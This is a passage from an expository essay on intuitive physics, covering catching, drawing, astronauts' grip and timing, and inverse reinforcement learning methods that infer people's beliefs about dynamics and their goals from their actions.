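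That doesn't rule out a single source of knowledge with a shared distortion, such as a tendency to straighten curves. Smith and colleagues object that people make similar mistakes when they describe motion in words, even if they haven't drawn anything first. A tendency to draw straight lines can't explain why someone says that a thrown ball speeds up.

Evidence from other judgments suggests that at least some tasks draw on a common source of knowledge. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* reports that people who do well on one task of physical inference tend to do well on others, even when the scenes look very different. Differences in spatial ability or working memory didn't explain this correlation. If drawing depends on the same resource, people's scores on those tasks should predict how well they draw a falling ball. Researchers could test this by collecting many more than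 four drawings per person.

### How much precision a task seems to need

Smith and colleagues suggest that people choose the easiest method that seems good enough. A bucket in slightly the wrong place misses the ball, so people placing one have reason to run a detailed simulation. But a student asked to draw the path on a diagram may reasonably think the researcher only wants the general direction. Many students in the first experiment didn't bother to continue their lines to the edge of the page.

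This would explain why straight, slanting paths were the most common kind of drawing among those the assistants could classify. Such a line correctly shows a ball going down and to the right, and the person who drew it may not mean that the path is straight. Schwartz and Black had proposed that people simulate the motion in realistic pictures but reason about abstract diagrams. That can't explain the second experiment, in which students saw the same pendulum as in the catching task and still drew the path badly.

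It is plausible that students' drawing errors mostly reflect low effort or a misunderstanding of the question, but none of these studies tested this. A study could pay students according to how close their drawn line comes to the true landing point. If their drawings then became as accurate as their catches, that would suggest the explanation is right. Making students draw to the edge of the screen was a small step toward such a test, and it didn't produce accurate curves.

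The walking drop is harder to explain this way. People trying to hit a mark with a ball while walking need to be precise, yet about half of the adults let go directly above it, so a need for precision isn't enough to make people use the right physics. They may not have realised that they needed to think about the ball's path, or their mental simulation may leave out the motion of carried objects.

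### Separate pathways for seeing and acting

Another explanation draws on Goodale and Milner's 1992 proposal that the brain processes what we see in two ways, one for conscious perception and one for guiding movement. Hills seem to be an example. *Perceived slant* (Witt and Proffitt, 2007) reports that a 5° hill looks to people as if it slopes at about 20°, but that measures based on action are accurate. People could similarly have one set of physical expectations for judging a falling ball and another for catching it.

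Zago and colleagues reported in 2004 that when people pressed a button as a falling ball passed a marker, their timing didn't seem to allow for gravity, although people do allow for it when they catch a ball at the same point.

However, Witt and Proffitt note that similar disagreements in other areas have turned out to come from the demands of the two responses, not from separate processes in the brain. Tilting your hand to match a slope and naming its angle in degrees are different tasks, and someone can see a hill accurately but be bad at estimating degrees.

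The pendulum results don't fit the two pathways neatly either. Students moved the bucket with a mouse, so by Zago and colleagues' standard they were making a perceptual judgment and shouldn't have allowed for gravity. But their answers reflected the curve gravity produces. Smith and colleagues point out that they measured only where people expected the ball to land, so people might still be wrong about when. In their second experiment, students also used a mouse but drew wrong paths, so moving a mouse wasn't what made the catches accurate.

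The puck experiment also counts against a strict separation. People learned about a puck's mass by watching a film, and this changed how long they held down a key. What people infer from watching must therefore be able to influence the knowledge that guides their actions.

Sliding a bucket with a mouse to catch the ball is close to answering a question, because it shows where the student thinks the ball will land, much as a cross on a diagram would. Only the releasing task required students to plan an action that would *cause* the right landing. The accurate catches therefore suggest that people can state good predictions when asked for a landing point rather than a whole path, though the catchers also earned points for being right.

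A contrast between bodily action and other responses would also fail to explain the puck results, because a mouse click is no more bodily than a key press. The click seems to have let people use Newtonian physics, while the key presses at first did not. One difference is that students knew the click would cut the cord at once, but they had to guess how the key turned time into speed. If they guessed wrong, an observer who saw only their key presses would attribute to them a false belief about friction, when their mistake was about the key.

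## When people know the right answer and act on the wrong one

In most of the mismatches so far, people described or drew an object's motion wrongly but handled the object well. People can also know how an object will move and still act on the wrong prediction. An astronaut knows that a ball drifting across the cabin won't speed up, yet reaches for it as if it will. Someone who inferred the astronaut's beliefs from the reach alone would wrongly conclude that the astronaut expected gravity to speed up the ball.

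### Catching a ball in orbit

In 1998, astronauts on the space shuttle's Neurolab mission caught balls launched towards them from the cabin ceiling. On Earth the balls would have sped up on the way down, but in orbit each kept a constant speed of 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 m/s. McIntyre, Zago and colleagues published the results in 2001. The shuttle carried only seven people, so the sample was tiny.

Jörges and López-Moliner (2017), in *Gravity as a Strong Prior*, recount that the astronauts consistently began moving their hands earlier, relative to the ball's arrival, than they did on Earth. They then turned their forearms partway back, possibly because they could see that the ball hadn't arrived yet. They still caught it because the task was easy enough to allow for poor timing.

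The formula for a catcher who ignores gravity also gives the error in the opposite case, when someone expects gravity to speed the ball up and it doesn't. If they start to move when they think a ball travelling at a constant speed v is λ seconds away, they will be too early by

gλ² / 2v.

With λ at 0.2 seconds, that is 280 milliseconds for the slowest ball, 115 for the middle one and 73 for the fastest, so people also have the most time to notice and correct the mistake with the slowest ball.

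The astronauts did the task on days 3, 9 and 15 of the flight. Their movements became smoother, but on day 15 they still started too early and their hands still didn't move as they had on Earth. By then they presumably knew how objects move in orbit, having lived among floating ones for two weeks.

Weightlessness could also have affected their timing in other ways. *Distance and Size Perception in Astronauts during Long-Duration Spaceflight* suggests that they may have thought the ball was closer than it was. But someone who sees all distances as too short should also see the ball as moving too slowly, and the two errors cancel. If a ball 1.4 m away and moving at 0.7 m/s looks 1.2 m away, it should seem to move at 0.6 m/s and still be two seconds away. Time may also feel different in orbit. *Altered gravity and time perception* describes a study in which astronauts counting out a minute on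 the International Space Station stopped about 15 seconds sooner than on Earth. We don't know whether intervals of a fraction of a second are distorted in the same way.

Astronauts can act on the right physics when the ball is imaginary. Gravano, Lacquaniti and Zago (2021), in *Mental imagery of object motion in weightlessness*, had seven astronauts throw an imaginary ball at the ceiling and catch it on the rebound, before, during and after a stay on the space station. The experimenters asked them to imagine normal gravity in some trials and weightlessness in others. If the ceiling is 1.2 m above the hand, a ball on Earth must be thrown at about 4.9 m/s or faster to reach it, and returns within a second. A weightless ball reaches the ceiling at any speed, and one thrown at 1 m/s takes 2.4 seconds to return. When the astronauts imagined weightlessness, they threw more slowly and waited longer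 before closing their hand, even before the flight.

The astronauts had ten seconds to picture each throw, and the instructions made it obvious that the two conditions should differ. Their throws may therefore have been more like acting out a stated prediction than making an ordinary catch. Still, the throws show that astronauts can use what they know about weightlessness to control their hands.

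### The same mistake on Earth

People also act too early on the ground, which is the best reason to doubt that weightlessness itself caused the early catches. In 2004, Zago and colleagues had people punch a ball that dropped behind a screen, while an image on the screen showed them where it was. When the image moved down at a constant speed, people punched too early. Lacquaniti, Bosco and colleagues (2013), in *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans*, point out that people can judge a constant speed well and don't have this trouble with targets that move horizontally.

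Zago and Lacquaniti (2005), in *Visual perception and interception of falling objects*, argue that the brain combines what the eyes measure with a prior guess about what is causing the motion. Jörges and López-Moliner build on this by treating Earth's gravity as a "strong prior", an expectation so precise that it outweighs evidence from the senses. For example, suppose a person's expectation of gravity has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and their visual estimate of acceleration has a standard deviation of 5 m/s². If they weight each by the inverse of its variance, the expectation counts 100 times as much, and a ball that isn't accelerating will seem to accelerate at about 9.7 m/s².

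In follow-up experiments that mixed constant-speed and accelerating targets, people got better at punching the constant-speed ones over five or six attempts, then stopped improving while still worse than they were with the accelerating ones. Their timing for accelerating targets didn't change, though it should have if they had revised their expectation of gravity. They may have instead waited longer before committing to a punch, until about 123 milliseconds before they expected the target to arrive. By the formula above, cutting λ from 200 to 123 milliseconds removes 62% of the error without any change in what the person expects gravity to do, so an observer who saw only the improvement could mistake it for a change of belief.

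Baurès and colleagues objected that the real ball behind the screen fell much faster than the image. At the lowest speed, people appeared from the image to have 214 milliseconds to hit the ball, but they had 24. This mismatch could explain why they didn't get better. Zago and colleagues replied that the difference nearly disappeared at the highest speed, 4.5 m/s, and people still punched early.

These experiments give stronger evidence that people acted wrongly than that they knew the right answer. Because people see acceleration poorly, some of those who punched early may have thought the target was speeding up.

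Signals from the inner ear can also affect how people time an interception. Senot and colleagues tested people on flights that produce about 20 seconds of weightlessness after 20 seconds of stronger than normal gravity. Passengers tried to intercept virtual balls, and during the weightless periods their errors reversed, as if gravity were pulling upwards, though they presumably didn't believe that it was. Lacquaniti and colleagues attribute the reversal to the gravity-sensing organs in the ear, which respond to a sudden loss of weight as they would to an upward pull.

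### Gripping an object that has no weight

If a strong expectation of gravity explains all these errors, people in orbit should treat objects as if they still had weight. In *Effect of Risks, Consequences, and Gravitational Priors on Sensorimotor Coordination*, Opsomer, Vandergooten and colleagues (2026) measured how hard 11 astronauts gripped an object while moving it, on the ground and during a stay of at least five months on the space station. The results were odder than this explanation predicts.

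When someone moves an object up and down on Earth, the load on their fingers is greatest at the bottom of the movement, where they have to support the object's weight and also accelerate it upwards. At the top, the object is accelerating downwards, so their fingers support less than its full weight. For a 200 g object with a peak acceleration of 5 m/s², the load is about 3 newtons at the bottom and 1 at the top. In orbit, it is 1 newton at both ends. An astronaut who still expected some weight would grip harder at the bottom.

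Euronews (2026) reports that the astronauts squeezed harder at the top, which would make sense if the object had negative weight and tended to float upwards. Scientific American's *Astronauts’ brains don’t fully adapt to moving in microgravity, new study finds* describes the grip as suited to an object as heavy as it would be on Earth. That explains why the grip was firm overall, but not why it was tighter at the top. Philippe Lefèvre, the study's senior author, told Euronews that it was a kind of illusion produced by expectation. The size-weight illusion may be similar, since it is also the opposite of what people expect.

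How firmly the astronauts grip an object also depends on what they want to avoid. Lionel Bringoux, a researcher not involved in the study, suggested to Scientific American that they were leaving a larger safety margin. Opsomer and colleagues found that grip depended on the object's kinetic energy as well as its load, and concluded that people account for how bad a slip would be as well as how likely it is. Someone can therefore grip a fast-moving object tightly without having the physics wrong.

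White, Gaveau and colleagues (2020), in *The gravitational imprint on sensorimotor planning and control*, cite evidence that people roughly match their grip to the new forces within minutes of a change in gravity, whereas catchers can take much longer to adapt their strategy. These findings are compatible with the astronauts' results if people soon correct most of the error but never quite correct the rest. However, they make it hard to attribute everything a person does to a single belief about gravity.

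### Aiming to one side of a target

A correct strategy can also fail after working at first. *The differential contribution of implicit and explicit priors during motion extrapolation* (Di Dona, Stottmeier and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2006 reaching experiment by Mazzoni and Krakauer as a case where two kinds of expectation compete and worsen performance. People moved a cursor to a target without seeing their hand, and the cursor went 45° to one side of the hand's direction. The researchers explained the rotation and told people to aim 45° the other way, at a neighbouring target. This worked immediately, but as people kept following the instruction, their movements drifted past the correct direction and the cursor began to miss.

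The usual explanation is that the motor system automatically corrects for the difference between where a person aims and where the cursor goes. That difference is still 45° when the cursor lands on the target, because the person was aiming at the neighbour. The automatic correction therefore adds to the deliberate one. If it removes 2% of the remaining difference with each movement (a figure chosen for illustration), then after n movements the cursor will miss by

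45° × (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

After 20 movements the error is about 15°, so the cursor misses a target 10 cm away by 2.6 cm. The hand is now moving 60° to the side, which would be correct if the cursor were rotated by 60°. But the person knows the rotation is 45°, and the automatic process hasn't finished learning even that. The action implies a belief in a 60° rotation only if we treat the sum of two corrections as one plan.

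### Remembering where an object vanished

Kozhevnikov and Hegarty's *Impetus beliefs as default heuristics* (2001) is the main source for the claim that physics training changes what people say without changing their fast expectations. People trained in physics answered questions about moving objects correctly when they had time to reflect, but their errors in remembering where a moving object had just vanished fitted the impetus belief.

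One such belief is that light objects rise faster than heavy ones, as if weight used up the upward force sooner. Without air resistance, two objects that leave the ground at the same speed rise to the same height, about 1.3 m at 5 m/s. With air resistance, the larger and heavier of two balls made of the same material rises slightly higher, so drag can't account for this belief, though it can partly account for the belief that heavy things fall faster. The mistake might come from everyday throwing, where the same effort sends a heavy ball off more slowly than a light one. A person who has learned this may expect the heavy ball to rise more slowly even when both start at the same speed.

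These errors seem to conflict with the accurate catches and releases in the pendulum study. Time may explain part of the difference, since the pendulum students weren't making snap responses, but the two studies also tested for different errors. The pendulum students always used the same ball, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a false belief about how weight affects motion. Someone could know the shape of a falling ball's path and still expect a heavier ball to land sooner.

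It is also unclear how much a remembered position reveals about what people expect. Psychologists call the forward error *representational momentum*. In the original 1984 experiment, Freyd and Finke showed people a bar in a series of increasingly tilted positions, followed by a test bar. People were more likely to say that the test bar matched the last position when it was 1° or 2° further on. Di Dona and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on the cause. Some think the error comes from predicting the motion, and others think it comes from simpler biases in vision or eye movements.

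I think there is a stronger reason not to count these responses as actions in the sense that matters here.

A catch or a throw succeeds only if the person is roughly right about how the object will move, so we can ask which beliefs about motion would make the action sensible. This doesn't work when someone is asked where a moving object vanished. The best answer is where they last saw it, so no belief about how it would have moved next makes it sensible to report a point further along its path. Pressing a key to answer also has no effect on the object. A remembered position is better treated as a third kind of measure, separate from stated predictions and action-implied beliefs, though it may reflect an automatic expectation.

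### Learning a speed and being told it

Di Dona and colleagues used the same memory error to compare expectations that people pick up without noticing with those they get from instructions. They ran three experiments with 60 people each. A bar rotated for a second at 30, 50 or 70° per second, then vanished. A quarter of a second later a test bar appeared, and people said whether it was at the same angle as the first bar when it vanished.

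In the first experiment, the average forward error grew from 0.16° at the slowest speed to 0.28° at the fastest. At those speeds, the bar turns that far in only about 4 or 5 milliseconds, while Lacquaniti and colleagues put the delay between seeing a moving target and responding to it at 110 milliseconds or more. If the error comes from a process that compensates for this delay, people's answers reflect very little of that compensation.

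In the other two experiments, the bar's colour indicated its speed for the first 660 trials. For the last 330, every bar turned at 50° per second whatever its colour. One group heard nothing about the colours, and the analysis left out the five people who noticed the link. The other group learned the rule from the experimenter and saw reminders between blocks, and the analysis kept the 49 who could repeat it afterwards. The average forward errors were:

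| | Colour paired with slow bars | Colour paired with fast bars |
|---|---|---|
| **Not told, colours informative** | 0.05° | 0.20° |
| **Not told, all bars at the same speed** | 0.17° | 0.01° |
| **Told, colours informative** | 0.15° | 0.33° |
| **Told, all bars at the same speed** | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Di Dona and colleagues conclude that the expectations people learned without noticing changed how fast the bars seemed to move, while the rule the second group was told affected only how they decided on an answer. When the rule stopped working, that group seems to have dropped it and relied on what they saw.

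The difference between the groups is less certain than it looks in the table. The effect of colour in the last phase differed between them by 0.18°, which is only about 1.8 standard errors based on the published averages and spreads, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The instructions had also become false by then, so the second group sensibly stopped using a wrong answer rather than knowing the right one and responding wrongly.

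An observer can't tell which way a person's expectation is wrong just from which way their response is wrong. The first group remembered the bars in the "fast" colour as having turned less far, probably because the bars looked slow compared with what they were used to. If they had simply expected that colour to move fast, they should have remembered those bars as having turned further. The astronauts' grip was also wrong in the opposite direction from the one their experience on Earth would suggest, whereas the catchers in orbit erred in line with that experience.

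### New physics, short deadlines and taught knowledge

Unfamiliar dynamics explain part of the pattern. In orbit, or with a rotated cursor, people's long-standing habits produce errors, and they can learn the new rule from a sentence much faster than they can adjust their movements through practice. But this doesn't explain the results for people trained in physics, who were answering questions about ordinary motion.

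Time pressure could explain the catches and punches, since nobody can reason about gravity in the last fifth of a second. It explains the grip results less well, because the astronauts had months to get used to weightlessness and moving an object up and down doesn't involve a sudden deadline.

A third common factor is that people got much of their correct knowledge from instruction. Physics students learn Newton's laws largely in words, and Mazzoni and Krakauer told people the correct strategy. By contrast, children who push a ball off a ledge accurately have had years of pushing things and no lessons in mechanics. This suggests that people act wrongly when the world stops matching their experience, and answer wrongly when nobody has taught them the rule. The walking drop is an exception, because adults have carried and dropped things all their lives and still often get both the answer and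 the action wrong.

However, people can act on what they have been taught. They hit the target as soon as they were told about the rotated cursor, and astronauts changed their imaginary throws when asked. In these cases, people could use what they knew to choose a movement before starting it. They had much less control over automatic corrections and split-second timing. If this distinction is right, a physics lesson should help people more with the walking drop, where they have several steps to choose a release point, than with catching a ball in orbit.

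## Estimating a person's physical beliefs and goals from actions alone

An astronaut who reaches too early for a ball seems to expect gravity to speed it up, but we can infer this only because we know they want to catch it. If they wanted to bat the ball back towards the ceiling, the same reach might be well timed. Programs that estimate people's physical beliefs likewise start with tasks in which the researcher knows the goal, then search for beliefs that would make the person's actions a good way to achieve it.

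Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2015), in *Inferring Learners' Knowledge From Their Actions*, developed a framework for estimating people's beliefs from their actions. They had educational games in mind, where a student's moves might reveal a misconception. In two lab experiments, the framework recovered people's beliefs about a simple environment. According to Reddy and colleagues, it could only choose from a list of candidate beliefs. Their 2018 method can also adjust its estimate of a belief by degrees, then use that estimate to infer what the person wants in a new task.

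### Working backwards from an action

The method needs a rule for how people choose. Reddy and colleagues give each action a in a situation s a value Q(s, a), which measures how good the person expects the consequences to be. The probability that the person takes the action is

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum covers every action a′ open to them. Someone who values one of two actions a single point above the other takes it 73% of the time. If the gap is three points, they take it 95% of the time. People therefore make mistakes under this rule, but seldom costly ones.

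The value of an action depends on what the person thinks it will lead to:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability the person assigns to action a leading from situation s to situation s′. R is the reward for getting there, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. V(s′), the value of being in s′, is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s′, a′)) over the actions a′ available there.

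T is the person's internal dynamics model, and R is their reward function. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that T matches the true physics and solve for R. Reddy and colleagues instead start by specifying R and solving for T.

Reddy and colleagues use only the situations and the actions, and look for the dynamics T that make the recorded actions most probable. A program would normally learn dynamics from what happened after each action, but that would recover the real physics and miss the person's mistaken beliefs, since a player who crashes didn't expect to.

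They also assume that the person's beliefs stay fixed. That assumption is reasonable for someone who has practised with a machine but still finds it awkward. It would be a poor one for the children on the conveyor belt, who changed their release point after a few drops.

### Why one goal is not enough

Suppose the program watches a player steer towards a single target. It could fit the player's actions very well with an absurd model in which the player expects only the keys they happened to press to lead straight to the target. A model in which the player expects every key to take them there at once, from any position, would be just as absurd, but it would fit less well because the choice rule would then predict random presses.

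Adding a second target shows why this explanation is absurd, because the rewards change from task to task but T has to stay the same. If pressing "left" in the middle of the screen supposedly carries the player to the first target, that can't also explain why they press "left" there to reach the second.

Counting the unknowns shows how many tasks the program might need. On a grid of 49 squares with four possible moves, a full table of beliefs contains 9,408 independent probabilities, because each of the 196 combinations of square and move needs 48. The player's behaviour on one task provides at most 147 independent move probabilities, three for each square. Even if the program saw the player aim for every square in turn, it would have only 7,203, which is fewer than the number of unknowns. Rawat and Rust make the same kind of comparison in general terms.

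Reddy and colleagues restrict the possible beliefs with a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data. They assume that a person may be wrong about which action does what, but expects only outcomes that some available action could really produce. A player might think that "left" moves them down, but not that it moves them through a wall. On the 49-square grid, this assumption cuts the number of unknowns from 9,408 to 588, few enough that four tasks could in principle determine them.

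The restriction suits people who mix up controls better than people who misunderstand physics. A walker carrying a ball can let go or keep holding it, and neither action makes the ball fall straight down. A program with this prior therefore couldn't represent the belief that a ball dropped while walking falls straight down.

### Simulated players with known mistakes

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated players, whose false beliefs they could choose. On the 49-square grid, they scrambled the players' beliefs about what the four keys did. The program recovered these beliefs more accurately when it had data from more tasks and when the scrambling was the same on every square. The prior helped when the scrambling was the same on every square, but had mixed effects when it varied across the grid.

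Another simulated player moved a dot with arrow keys. Each press changed the dot's velocity, so the dot kept drifting afterwards, but the player believed that each press moved the dot a certain distance and that it then stopped. As a result, the player overshot the target, turned back and overshot again, or flew off the screen. The program correctly inferred that the player believed the dot had no inertia.

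The method could then use a player's recovered beliefs to infer the player's goals. In the grid world, a standard program that assumed the players knew the true dynamics failed to learn their rewards, while one that used the fitted beliefs learned them accurately. A program that tried to learn rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the method that first learned the beliefs from actions toward known goals.

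These tests show that the calculation works when people choose the way the program assumes. The simulated players were built to choose that way, so the tests can't show whether real people do.

### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave the program nine tasks with known goals. After a short practice, each person made 45 attempts without help and 45 with it, and the order varied between people.

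Without help, players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. To explain their actions, the program could change seven settings of the game's physics, including its speed and engine power. It compared 100 random combinations of these settings, so in this study too it chose from a list. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings, and the best fit was a game that ran slower than the real one, with weaker forces and gentler motion.

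The program then used the fitted model to help the player. When the player pressed a key, it worked out where the craft would have gone in the slower game, and chose the action whose result in the real game came closest to that. For example, if the player expects a thruster to tilt the craft by 1° but it would really tilt it by 3°, the program might do nothing, because 0° is closer to 1° than 3° is.

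With this help, people landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. They also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
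| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The last two rows fit the theory well. The program often replaced what people pressed, yet they felt that it did what they meant. They also thought they understood the physics better, which suggests that the craft now behaved more as they expected.

But people may feel that they understand any game better when it goes well, and this one had become easier in other ways. With help, the craft moved 30% more slowly and people switched between actions faster, at 84 actions a minute instead of 18. Reddy and colleagues treat the better landings as a reason for confidence in the fitted model. A stronger test would have added a third condition in which the program steadied the craft without using the players' supposed beliefs.

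Nobody asked the players to predict anything. We can't infer from a high rating for understanding the physics where someone thinks the lander will be in two seconds if they leave the engine off. The study therefore can't show whether players would have described the slower game the program attributed to them, or described the real one correctly and still crashed.

The omission matters because the paper uses people's drawings of pendulums to introduce false internal models, but estimates those models from how people steer. Smith and colleagues later found that drawings and actions disagree. The drawings also inspired the simulated player who believed there was no inertia. This player expected the dot to stop immediately, which is a different mistake from the impetus belief.

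### Slow reactions, unsteady hands and simple plans

All seven settings in the lander study described the game rather than the player, so the program could not attribute crashes to late reactions. If people crashed because they reacted late, it would have searched for a version of the physics in which reacting late made sense.

A simplified lander shows how large this error could be. Suppose gravity is 1.6 m/s², about as strong as on the Moon, and the engine pushes upwards at 3.2 m/s². A craft falling at 4 m/s then slows by 1.6 m/s every second with the engine on, and needs 4² / (2 × 1.6) = 5 m to stop. A player who knows this but responds a quarter of a second late will fire the engine 3.95 m above the ground, when the craft is falling at 4.4 m/s. That would be the right moment only if gravity were 0.75 m/s², so the program would estimate that the player thought gravity was less than half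 as strong as it is.

More varied data could reveal the delay. If the same player starts from 8 m/s and is again a quarter of a second late, the implied gravity is about 1.2 m/s². A false belief about gravity should give the same figure at both speeds. In the lander study, the program fitted the same model to each player's own attempts as to those of earlier players. This could mean that the players shared a belief, but it could equally mean that they had similar reaction times or that the list of models was too coarse to tell the players apart.

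Another approach is to include the delay in the model. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, did this with two monkeys that moved a cursor using electrical activity recorded from their brains. Because the researchers had written the rule that turned this activity into movement, they knew the cursor's true dynamics exactly. One monkey took 100 milliseconds to respond to what it saw, and the other took 133. Yet their commands pointed more directly at the target when measured from the cursor's current position than from where they had last seen it, so they seemed to be predicting its current position.

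Golub and colleagues assumed that each monkey aimed straight at the target from wherever it thought the cursor was. They then estimated how the monkey expected its brain activity to move the cursor. The difference between this internal model and the rule that actually moved the cursor explained about 65% of the errors in aim, and the result held in attempts not used to fit the model. Random noise in the monkeys' senses or movements can't easily explain this, because noise doesn't follow a consistent pattern across attempts. Some other consistent habit could still explain the errors, and the monkeys couldn't report what they expected.

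Noise can also lead a program to infer the wrong beliefs when a person plans around it. Suppose the walker from earlier, moving at 1.5 m/s, knows that their release time varies by about a tenth of a second and that there is a drain just beyond the mark. They might sensibly aim 15 cm short by letting go 0.83 m before the mark. A program that ignored the drain would infer that they expected the fall to take longer, with gravity of about 6.6 m/s² instead of 9.8. Reddy and colleagues' choice rule allows for random mistakes, but not for people who leave a margin because they expect to make them.

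Researchers can also include this noise in the model. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) cites a 2021 method that does so for inverse optimal control, the version of inverse reinforcement learning that came from control engineering.

Reddy and colleagues also raise the possibility that a player knows the physics perfectly but doesn't have time to work through it, and so plans with something simpler. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) gives evidence that people simplify in this way. In its account, people start planning before they have pictured the whole scene. They simulate a few steps, look around for objects that might matter next, and add only those to the mental picture. Someone imagining a walk across a cluttered kitchen may therefore leave out a chair they know is there.

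One could test for this by pausing the game before each decision. The extra time should help a player who had been taking mental shortcuts, but not one who is wrong about gravity.

People may also make mistakes because they are attending to something else. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses demonstrations in which people neglect some features of a task. The robot directs the person's attention to those features, then asks for new demonstrations. It assumes that the person has the same goal in both sets, but allows the care they give each feature to differ between sets. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) instead models limits on how far operators reason, and updates its estimate while the person and robot work together. Where Reddy and colleagues' program would attribute a mistake to false beliefs about physics, the first of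 these systems could attribute it to inattention and the second to shallow reasoning.

### When the goal is unknown too

If the researcher doesn't know the goal, the actions alone allow almost any belief. Rawat and Rust describe a reward that fits all behaviour perfectly, which is to give each action a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it:

R(s, a) = log P(a | s).

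The probabilities in any situation add up to one, so V(s) = log 1 = 0 everywhere, and the term containing the person's expectations drops out of the value equation. The walker simply likes opening their hand above the mark, and could believe anything about where the ball will go.

We can rule out this answer by assuming that people care about outcomes, such as where the ball lands. But the walker who lets go above the mark could still be aiming for the mark, if they expect the ball to fall straight down, or for the point 0.68 m beyond it, if they expect the ball to keep moving forward as it falls.

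Watching the same person in different conditions helps only if the person sees the difference. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can reveal their rewards, up to a constant. The proof doesn't help if the person misunderstands the dynamics. For example, a walker who thinks the ball falls straight down would treat dropping it onto a table and dropping it onto the floor as the same environment.

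Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, accept that nobody can learn anything useful from behaviour without assumptions, but argue that these needn't include perfect rationality. In their framework, the researcher fixes some features of the person and estimates the rest. The framework treats false beliefs about the dynamics as one such feature, separate from randomness in people's actions and limits on how complicated their decisions can be. This makes the researcher's assumptions explicit, but a wrong assumption about one feature can still distort the estimates of the others.

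A program can also estimate a person's wants and beliefs together if we assume something about how accurate the beliefs are. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out that without such an assumption, the program can't tell whether a person values an outcome or is falsely optimistic about reaching it. They add a setting, λ, for how well the researcher thinks the person understands the environment. The higher λ is, the more the program favours beliefs that would have predicted what happened.

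Wei and colleagues found that a high λ made their program more reliable in simulated control tasks. For the walking drop, however, a high λ would bias the program towards the wrong answer. Because the ball does travel forward, the program would tend to infer that the walker expected it to and therefore wanted to miss the mark. With a low λ, the program would have little basis for favoring either explanation.

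How badly a mistake about beliefs distorts the estimated goal is a separate matter, which Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, examined mathematically. They proved that a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can, in the worst case, produce a huge error in the reward. But the proof uses a contrived person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the program observes. In better-behaved cases, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average mismatch between the person's real and predicted behaviour. That mismatch, in turn, is at most proportional to

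Δ / (1 − γ)²,

where Δ is the largest error in the assumed beliefs about the dynamics. If γ is 0.99, dividing by (1 − γ)² multiplies Δ by 10,000. The result is therefore good evidence that better models eventually help, but it says little about how much harm a given false belief does.

Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander attempts from 10 people, this time with the position of the landing pad as the unknown reward. The players again seemed not to allow properly for gravity, and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A program that assumed they were flying well might therefore place the pad too near the middle. The estimated position improved when the researchers replaced that assumption step by step with a model trained to imitate the players.

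The imitation didn't model why the players crashed, so finding the pad didn't require knowing whether they misunderstood gravity or reacted slowly. The cause would matter if conditions changed. If the game ran at half speed, for example, people with slow reactions should do much better, and a program that had learned from their old crashes would misinterpret their actions.

### What newer methods assume

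The basic equations have changed little since 2018. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the same choice rule and value equation, and notes that machine learning and economics arrive at the same model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies a one-step version to language models that move between states. This version treats the result of every move as known, so if an agent were wrong about where a move leads, it would record the mistake as a preference.

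Scaling up has made this problem easier to overlook. Many newer programs learn directly from records of what people did and what happened next, without modelling the dynamics. Rawat and Rust warn in their August 2026 review that these programs still rely on the assumption that people have accurate expectations, although it is no longer a separate part of the model. Such a program would analyse the crashed landers as if the players had foreseen the crashes.

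*General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that a competent agent's actions can reveal a good deal about the dynamics of its environment. It gives a procedure for extracting a model of the environment from the agent's choices, with an error that depends on how well the agent performs. The procedure recovers the real dynamics, which may differ from the model the agent uses to choose its actions. Recovering the agent's own model would take further assumptions about the agent's consistency. The procedure can also underestimate what an agent knows, because an agent may have learned how its environment works and still act poorly.

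*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) allows for several models of the world that may fit the same behaviour, and considers what the agent might do in a new situation under each of them. For the walker, this would mean keeping both explanations and checking where their predictions differ. Under both, the walker will release the ball at the same point if they drop it again at the same speed and height. But if the walker stands still, someone who wants to hit the mark will hold the ball over the mark, while someone who wants to hit the point 0.68 m beyond it will hold the ball over that point.

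That check works because standing still removes the physics people disagree about. Such a check is harder to find for a lander, which is always moving. Rawat and Rust report that relatively little work has tried to tell whether people act badly because they can't find the best action or because they have false beliefs. They cite the study of tennis players as one that attributes poor choices of serve to false beliefs. But that study infers the players' beliefs by assuming that they choose well given what they believe, so a player who knew the odds but served out of habit could look the same as one who had the odds wrong.

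## Which belief to use when inferring what a person wants

A program like Reddy and colleagues' can estimate how a person believes objects move from actions whose goals are known, then use that estimate to infer the goals of other actions. If the person has also said how they think objects move, and their statement differs from the estimate, the goal the program infers can depend on which belief it uses.

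### One drop and two marks

Suppose a person walks past two marks on the floor at 1.5 m/s, carrying a ball 1 m above the floor. They reach mark B first, and mark A is 0.68 m farther on. They let go of the ball directly above B, and they say that dropped objects fall straight down. Which mark did they want to hit?

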